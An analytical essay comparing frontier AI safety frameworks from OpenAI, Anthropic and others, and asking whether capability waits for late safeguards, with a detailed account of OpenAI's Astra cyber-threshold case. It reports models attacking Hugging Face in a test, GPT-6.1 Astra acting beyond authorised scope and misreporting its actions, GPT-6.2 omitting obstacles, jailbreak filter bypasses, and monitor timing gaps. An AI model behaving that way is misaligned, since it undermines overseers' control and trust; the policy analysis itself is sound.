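Other passages in OpenAI's framework are stricter, requiring systems with Critical capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, regardless of deployment plans. Together, the two rules are most naturally read as requiring OpenAI to halt until it has a standard for safeguards, then continue only with safeguards that meet it. That reading would remove most of the difference between requiring safeguards to be specified and requiring them to work.

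OpenAI did not explain how the stricter rule would operate. The framework's detailed security practices and examples of safeguards apply to the High standard. The three options it gives the Safety Advisory Group for judging whether safeguards are sufficient all concern a proposed deployment, not a training run. The chief executive would therefore have no written standard for deciding whether development could resume.

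*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when it announced in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it was still promising to revise the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework a month earlier.

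### Does the fivefold indicator come too late?

A critique from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold would trigger too late and that nobody could measure it. It rejects the leading indicator because a model that does research better than the best humans is already past the point where a warning would help. It calculates that the lagging indicator would allow roughly three years' worth of progress before the trigger, if "several months" means six and progress jumps straight to five times its old pace and stays there.

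The arithmetic is slightly off. Half a year at five times the normal pace is two and a half years of progress, or six or seven of OpenAI's four-week generations. Three years of progress would take a little over seven months. If "several months" meant three, they would yield 15 months of progress.

However, assuming a sudden jump is a mistake in the other direction. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, it would average three times normal, so that year would contain three years of progress. Another six months at the full pace would bring the total to five and a half years of progress in 18 months. The critique's main point therefore still holds despite its mistake.

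The critique also contrasts OpenAI's fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's doubling. The two thresholds differ little in accumulated progress, because a year at double pace produces two years of progress and OpenAI's six months at five times the pace produce two and a half. They differ more in how fast the company is moving when it reaches the threshold. If safeguards take nine months to build and development continues meanwhile, a company at double pace makes 18 months' worth of progress before they are ready, while a company at five times the pace makes almost four years' worth.

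The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or say how long "several months" is. The critique adds that estimates of progress in training methods are very uncertain. It cites one from Epoch AI, a research institute, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that errors this large might hide a fivefold acceleration.

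That suggestion is somewhat overstated. The top of Epoch's range is about 3.2 times the bottom. If estimates of the pace in 2024 and the pace today had independent errors of that size, a measured fivefold speed-up could mean a true one of about 2.2 to 11 times. OpenAI could be fairly sure that progress had accelerated, but it could not tell whether it had reached its own threshold or was less than halfway there.

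OpenAI's best defence is that its framework requires safeguards before the lagging indicator is met. The High threshold comes earlier and requires strong security. OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold. Because a speed-up must last several months to count, one unusually quick release would not halt the company. On this view, the fivefold indicator is a backstop in case all the other measures fail.

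This answers much of the objection about timing but strengthens the objection about measurement. An early halt would depend on a forecast, and OpenAI doesn't specify how to make the forecast or the probability at which it must act. It also doesn't make clear whether a forecast would trigger the halt itself or only the additional safeguards.

The people making that forecast would have a large commercial interest in the result, so the critique proposes that independent bodies make the decision. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document published with that model, named an external evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement. OpenAI's framework allows outside evaluation, but only when the company judges that a deployment warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

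The critique proposes a replacement trigger that would require a halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. It estimates that this would leave about two years to prepare if the horizon doubled every three and a half months. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, that is about right if the two months include every hour of the day. But METR's horizons measure working time, and two months of 40-hour weeks is only about 350 hours, which the horizon would reach in about 15 months at the same doubling rate.

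A fixed number would be easier to enforce than "superhuman", but METR's current tasks give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours. Someone would first have to build tests about 20 times as long and have people complete enough of them for comparison.

### Anthropic's affirmative case

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, set two AI research thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic then required its ASL-3 security standard, designed to protect model weights from most attackers other than states that specifically target the company. It expected meeting the standard to take the work of about 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

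Anthropic had already adopted ASL-3 protections in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, so the main new requirement when a model reached AI R&D-4 would be the affirmative case. This required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would include evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, an account of monitoring and other safeguards, and the overall reasoning.

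A requirement to make an affirmative case is harder to meet superficially than a list of measures. A company can meet a listed requirement by installing a monitoring system, even if a capable model could easily evade it. To make an affirmative case, the company has to explain why the monitoring would catch that model. This also becomes harder as models improve, since evidence that was convincing for a weak model may not be for a strong one. The affirmative case can therefore track safety readiness itself, but only if someone is willing to reject a poor argument. In version 2.2, that job fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

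Anthropic's policy also did not make clear whether training had to wait for the affirmative case or could continue while Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic listed the case among the required safeguards and committed generally not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. But the specific rule for pausing training mentioned only the security standard, and according to a footnote, meeting that standard alone was enough for training to continue. The footnote compared the security standard with the one for public deployment and did not mention the affirmative case.

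The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defined it as a year, observed or projected, in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. It estimated the average growth rate in that period at 35-fold a year by multiplying three factors: 4.2 for the computing power used in training, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years at that rate give about 1,200-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

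The last factor, improvements after training, was an informal estimate, and the threshold is very sensitive to it. The threshold would be about 550-fold growth if those improvements had contributed a factor of 2, and about 2,200-fold if they had contributed a factor of 4. Anthropic's threshold was therefore more precise than OpenAI's, but not necessarily much more accurate. It had the advantage of counting projected growth, which would let the company act before a whole year of acceleration had passed.

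Anthropic expected to require another affirmative case at AI R&D-5, as well as security that might need to exceed its unfinished ASL-4 standard.

Anthropic never declared that a model had reached AI R&D-4 while version 2.2 was in force, but it reported on misalignment before the threshold formally required it to. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model that followed, and it now published the one for Opus 4.6.

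### What version 3 put in its place

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole structure with version 3, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. The new version is built on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all of the company's deployed models. It also dropped the commitment to pause automatically when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not require it to hold back capability until safeguards are ready.

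Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated July 2026, opens with recommendations for safety across the industry, followed by rules for the roadmap, the reports, external review and governance. A change in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3 is stronger than its predecessor in this respect, because people outside the company's management can have its reasoning checked. Reviewers can expose a weak argument, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to have a good one before it continues training.

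Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of how the new goals work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

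The goal was ambitious and Anthropic defined in advance how it would judge success, so it is evidence that a roadmap can get safety work done. But its deadline was a fixed date, regardless of how fast AI progressed. If a dangerous capability had arrived in August, the goal would still have been due in January, and nothing in it would have delayed the capability. Under the old policy, safeguards were due whenever AI reached the threshold.

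### Halting, withholding and reporting

A clause ties capability to safety most tightly when it halts development. OpenAI's Critical threshold does this, subject to the doubt about "specified", and so did the security requirements in Anthropic's version 2.2. Microsoft makes a general promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Similarly, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. But G42's 2025 framework set thresholds only for biological threats and cyberattacks, so it had no research threshold that could trigger the pause.

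Withholding deployment is a weaker constraint, and how much weaker depends on what counts as deployment. Google DeepMind originally required a safety case before it made a model generally available. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its advanced research thresholds. That removes much of the weakness, because a company has to use a model on a large scale to speed up its research greatly. But training can continue while deployment is withheld, and the 2026 version of the policy lets Google DeepMind wait until a model reaches the threshold to decide on specific safeguards.

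Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its threshold without appropriate safeguards. If Amazon did not count internal use as deployment, it could keep automating its AI research with such a model while waiting to release it.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, belongs in this middle group. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European rules, and it treats self-improvement as one source of a wider risk that humans lose control of a model. Its highest tier covers models that outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide attempts to evade control. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. This implies that development also needs approval, but OpenAI explicitly rules out only deployment.

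Reporting links capability to safety most weakly, and Anthropic's version 3 depends on it more than the other policies do. Reports can still affect what a company does, because investors, regulators and its own staff read them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a company filing showing that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, based on the progress it expected. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company also moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January and raised the safety standards that it must meet first. Anthropic presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. For that model, at least, it delayed training for the sake of safety even though its policy no longer contained an automatic halt.

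OpenAI also tightened its practice before revising its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety cases and two reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to internal deployment and one before external deployment. These reviews apply whether or not anyone thinks a model has reached a threshold, which avoids some of the difficulty of measuring self-improvement. They also control when employees can start using a model for practical work. But they come after the initial training, so they do not themselves limit how capable a model can become during the research stage.

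At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate that sufficient safeguards are in place before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. If OpenAI adopted this wording for its own self-improvement threshold, a written specification would no longer be enough to end a halt.

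## Does capability have to wait if the safeguards are late?

Capability development has to wait for late safeguards only if the developer has promised to wait and keeps that promise. If a developer sets thresholds and required safeguards but no rule for when to stop, it can find out that its safety work is late, but it has no obligation to slow down.

The lag then builds up. Suppose again that thresholds are two doublings apart, capability doubles every 89 days, and one team needs nine months for each set of safeguards. Without a stop clause, capability crosses a threshold about every six months, so the safeguards fall another three months behind each time and are about a year late by the fourth threshold. A stop clause prevents this lag by holding capability at each threshold until the safeguards are ready.

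A pairing without a stop clause could still do some good, because a company that has publicly named the safeguards it needs will be embarrassed not to have them and may build them faster. That would shorten the lead time, L, without making capability wait. Anthropic removed its stop clause in February 2026, which made it a practical question whether embarrassment is enough.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

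In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. It told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules. It expected the requirements for its next level of models to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

The first policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund (2026) quote its example in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. A clearly bad actor would have to be scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would have to be useful in stopping it, so a merely careless competitor would not have qualified. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, called the exception "a narrow case".

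Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government.

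Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language about pausing. For each threshold, it now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, carry out alignment assessments and publish reports. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

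Anthropic also added commitments that aim to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still included both the recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do or it has a clear lead. Its existing safeguards stay in place, so the change affects only what it must do at future thresholds.

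### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore removed the stop clause before a competitor had given it grounds to use the exception.

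Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, is more pessimistic about the company's rivals. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity, whereas in a typical collective action problem everyone would rather wait together than race. A promise to wait as long as others wait might help bring about a general pause if Anthropic's description is right, but it will rarely take effect if Karnofsky is right.

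Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing by itself would alert others to the danger. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later it still could not show whether the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low or high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and reports that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

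Anthropic's second reason concerns security. Its old policy implied that it would have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves once it reached AI R&D-5 or the higher weapons threshold. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so severely that the effect would be similar.

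Anthropic supports this point with RAND's judgement that level 5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own industry recommendations call for roughly level 4 security at the research threshold, so RAND's judgement doesn't show that the recommended standard is out of reach. Karnofsky's estimate is more relevant, though he does not break it down. Anthropic deserves some credit for rejecting the option of defining its unfinished ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards so that compliance would be easy.

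In the illustration, this case has a warning time of about two years and a much longer lead time. The rule C ≤ S then requires a long wait, as a rule about relative speed should when safety is far behind. Karnofsky objects that one company should not have to wait that long while its rivals carry on.

### Does an expensive threshold distort the tests?

Anthropic's third reason is potentially more damaging to the thesis, because it would apply even to a company with no rivals. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He had been pushing for the new policy for a year, so he had an interest in describing the old one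 as harmful, but the admission is unflattering to his employer.

As the illustration shows, this pressure is worst when the rule matters most. A developer that declares that a threshold has been reached faces a delay of L − W. If the safeguards are ready, the delay is zero and the developer loses little by being honest. As safety falls further behind, the delay grows, and so does the temptation to interpret an ambiguous test favourably.

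Suppose the tests can tell when a model reaches the threshold only to within one doubling of capability either way. A cautious developer would declare the threshold reached one doubling early, and a lenient one would declare it reached one doubling late. If capability doubles every four months, their declarations would be eight months apart, almost as long as the nine months needed to build the safeguards, and neither developer would have to lie. The lenient developer would appear to obey C ≤ S throughout, because it would compare its safeguards with its own estimate of capability.

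Companies' decisions only partly fit the idea that developers declare thresholds more readily when doing so burdens them less. Anthropic erred on the side of caution in May 2025, when it could put the safeguards in place without undue burden. It declared its research threshold in November 2026, after it had removed the automatic halt. Both decisions fit that idea, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached a Critical threshold, even though its framework required a halt at that level. A heavy burden may therefore bias a developer's judgement without preventing it from declaring a threshold.

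One remedy is to make the developer prove that a model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy already did this, and Karnofsky felt the pressure anyway. Version 3 instead lets Anthropic report a high risk without having to stop. Karnofsky argues that this makes honesty easier, and he is probably right. But the report then no longer limits capability, so Anthropic may do less to prevent a gap between capability and safety even as it measures that gap more accurately.

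A commenter called aysja draws a different lesson in a reply to Karnofsky's post, arguing that if the prospect of a pause distorts a company's view of its own models, there is reason to doubt that the company can govern itself. Karnofsky answers that he was describing the kind of psychological pressure anyone feels about admitting a mistake, not pressure from executives. That may clear Anthropic's managers of blame, but a bias affects a test in the same way whatever its source.

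A more direct solution would be to let someone who has nothing to lose from the answer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky sees practical obstacles even to having outsiders review Anthropic's reports. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work, so a reviewer without conflicts of interest is hard to find. Version 3.0 made external review mandatory only for very capable models, although Anthropic was already trying it on earlier models.

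### The arguments over version 3

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change if it was not going to keep its promise. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future trust and coordination harder. He also finds it perverse for Karnofsky to treat public anger as a further reason to avoid commitments, since that anger was the only means of enforcing a voluntary one.

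Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the dispute is partly about what its staff led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He cites a comment by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he was explaining what the policy required, not promising that it would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, supports version 3 of the policy but concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

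Karnofsky says that voluntary pauses were never a core goal of the policies he helped to design. In 2023 METR proposed letting developers continue in some circumstances if others would not slow down, provided those who continued admitted that their scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky repeated the idea of an escape clause in his 2024 primer. This is a good defense of his own consistency but a weaker one of Anthropic, which wrote a much narrower exception in 2023 and publicly stressed its promise to pause.

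The disagreement that matters most for how fast capability advances relative to safety is whether Anthropic will build safeguards as quickly without a stop clause. Mowshowitz thinks missing a public goal won't hurt the company enough to make it invest in safeguards. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal. He compares the old security standards to asking a runner for a world record, when the runner would go faster by trying for a personal best.

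His main example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers built filters for dangerous questions largely because the policy required strong protection, and many teams then had to cooperate to keep them working. Habryka doubted that the protection was worth much and suggested that about ten hours' effort would defeat it. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not then cover. A researcher involved in that attack said that his team later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed.

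Even if the filters were a success, Anthropic built them while it still had a stop clause, so we can't tell from them whether embarrassment alone would have been enough. The red-teaming goal that Anthropic completed in October 2026, almost three months early, is better evidence for Karnofsky's view because no halt depended on it. But Anthropic had chosen that goal partly because it looked achievable, and a safeguard that a dangerous model needs may not be achievable.

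In remarks to *Time* that Mowshowitz quotes, Painter, of METR, raised another concern, a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A stop clause creates such a moment because the company has to do something visible when it reaches the threshold. Without the clause, each report could describe slightly more risk than the last.

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3 negatively but became more positive after studying it more closely. They decided that the Risk Reports and the roadmap add significant value and help make up for the lost pause. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. In their account, Anthropic had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It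 could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks and plans.

Their comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they already thought likely. But not pausing is the outcome a stop clause is meant to prevent, and the comparison assumes it. They also suggest strengthening the third option by having Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would not make capability development wait, but it would directly affect the pace of safety work, without depending on a threshold test or on what competitors do.

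### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI kept its stop clauses but gave itself a way to relax them. Under the 2025 framework, it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the other company has done this, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

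OpenAI's policy is stricter here than version 2 of Anthropic's, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold and set no minimum for them. OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than its least careful rival, but if that rival has almost none, OpenAI could still reduce its own a lot.

The condition about overall risk should be much harder to meet for AI research than for weapons. A terrorist can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so once one such model is available, a second may add little danger. But each company adds its own risk of losing control of a model. If two companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 2 per cent. Taken literally, the condition would rarely let OpenAI lower its safeguards at the self-improvement threshold just because a rival had done so.

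But a rival's behaviour can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the adjustment clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not commit to confirming that risk rigorously or announcing how it affected the decision. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because other companies had raised the baseline, without OpenAI formally changing its requirements.

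### When waiting depends on rivals

The clauses differ most in what they require when a company does not know how careful its rivals are.

| Policy | Rivals have comparable safeguards | The company cannot tell | A rival lacks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Wait | Wait | Wait, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Wait | Wait | May lower its safeguards if the rival has passed the threshold or is about to |
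| OpenAI, 2025 | Wait | Wait | May lower its safeguards, on the conditions above |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Aims to follow the industry recommendations | No duty to wait | No duty to wait, unless it has a clear lead |

The 2023 policy comes close to C ≤ S. With an exception for careless rivals, the rule becomes roughly

C ≤ the higher of S and R,

where R is the highest threshold that a rival has passed without adequate safeguards. A company may go as far as its own safeguards allow, or as far as a careless rival has already gone. It can catch up with that rival but not overtake it. If every developer followed this rule, nobody could be the first to pass a threshold without safeguards, so capability across the industry would still have to wait for safety. The words "about to pass" weaken this, because two companies running level could each decide that the other was about to go first.

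Version 3 has the opposite default. If every developer adopted it, each could go ahead while unsure about the others, even if all would have preferred to wait. Relative speed would be limited again only if developers could show one another that they were keeping to the limit. Karnofsky doubts that companies can do this today, because they know little about their rivals' safeguards and even less about the models rivals use only internally, which are the most likely to cross a research threshold first.

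## What did OpenAI do when a model reached a Critical threshold?

In August 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused part of its work on the model, wrote new safeguards and released it within four weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The case is the clearest test so far of whether an if-then commitment can hold capability back, but it is not a clean one, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which other OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

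### What the framework required

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single attacker with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

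The stop clause, the same as for self-improvement, required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI still had not added those safeguards to its framework when Astra arrived.

OpenAI had some warning, because it had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity six months earlier, in February 2026. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then and could build on those in August. But it had not published what a Critical model would require.

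### From the first warning to release

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools, but it did not halt all work on the model. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

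On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two larger delays to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that the models were aligned.

A significant number of other workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first. This order speeds up safety relative to capability, because some safety research could resume while capability research was still waiting.

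OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It did not say exactly when the hold on the large run began. Since the hold followed the July incident, it lasted less than two months, which is less than half a doubling if capability doubles every four months.

OpenAI declared on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

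Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra created a web page that could run commands on a computer when someone opened the page in the browser. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

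### The new safeguards and their cost

OpenAI wanted to prevent malicious users from getting Astra to help with an attack, and to prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had requested.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also used separate filters and monitored accounts. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk.

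OpenAI combined alignment training with monitoring to protect against Astra's own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes new controls on internal use. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and required new Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. After a model passed, OpenAI limited its use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. These rules are themselves small if-then commitments, because each new version must pass the tests before it can be used.

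The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore keep running for an hour after the first suspicion even if everyone followed the procedure.

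OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. (Inference means running a model rather than training it.) If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17 per cent less for the monitored work. Because this reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does, it could slow capability research slightly even after all the paused work has resumed.

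OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems, but gave no total. It said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the access restrictions would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

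### The framework OpenAI still had to revise

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its new rules already went further by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol only High in cybersecurity, so this safeguard no longer depended on a model reaching Critical.

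OpenAI had apparently still not published the promised revision by early December. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI judged both models against the existing thresholds and found both Critical in cybersecurity. It had therefore released at least three Critical models without publishing the revision it had expected to complete before releasing the first.

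GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that the company's monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without citing any capability threshold. It had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model had not accurately disclosed its actions.

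Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved by giving up less easily on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would act without permission. Persistence may make an agent both more useful and harder to keep within limits.

OpenAI therefore based its decision on a judgement of readiness, not on a capability threshold. It later said the same, explaining that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Unlike a capability threshold alone, such a judgement can stop a model that behaves worse than its predecessor but is no more capable.

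But OpenAI did not publish the score a model needed to meet its standard. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, it reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell whether it met the original standard or OpenAI lowered the standard.

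Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. The objection applies even when the company decides well, because the public still depends on it to decide well the next time.

### The case that capability waited for safeguards

If the thesis is right, developers will delay advances in capability when safeguards are late, and OpenAI did delay some. It held back both a product release and the large run for future versions of Astra, so the next advance in capability was also delayed.

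OpenAI also applied its stop clause more strictly than its wording, which required only that safeguards be specified. It kept each workload paused until it met the new requirements, and restarted the large run only after putting them in place. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. This suggests that the difference between specifying a safeguard and having a working one mattered less in practice.

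The short delay is consistent with this reading. If OpenAI could build adequate safeguards in a few weeks, a rule about relative speed should require it to wait only that long. A longer halt would have delayed useful work, including cyber defence, without making the model safer.

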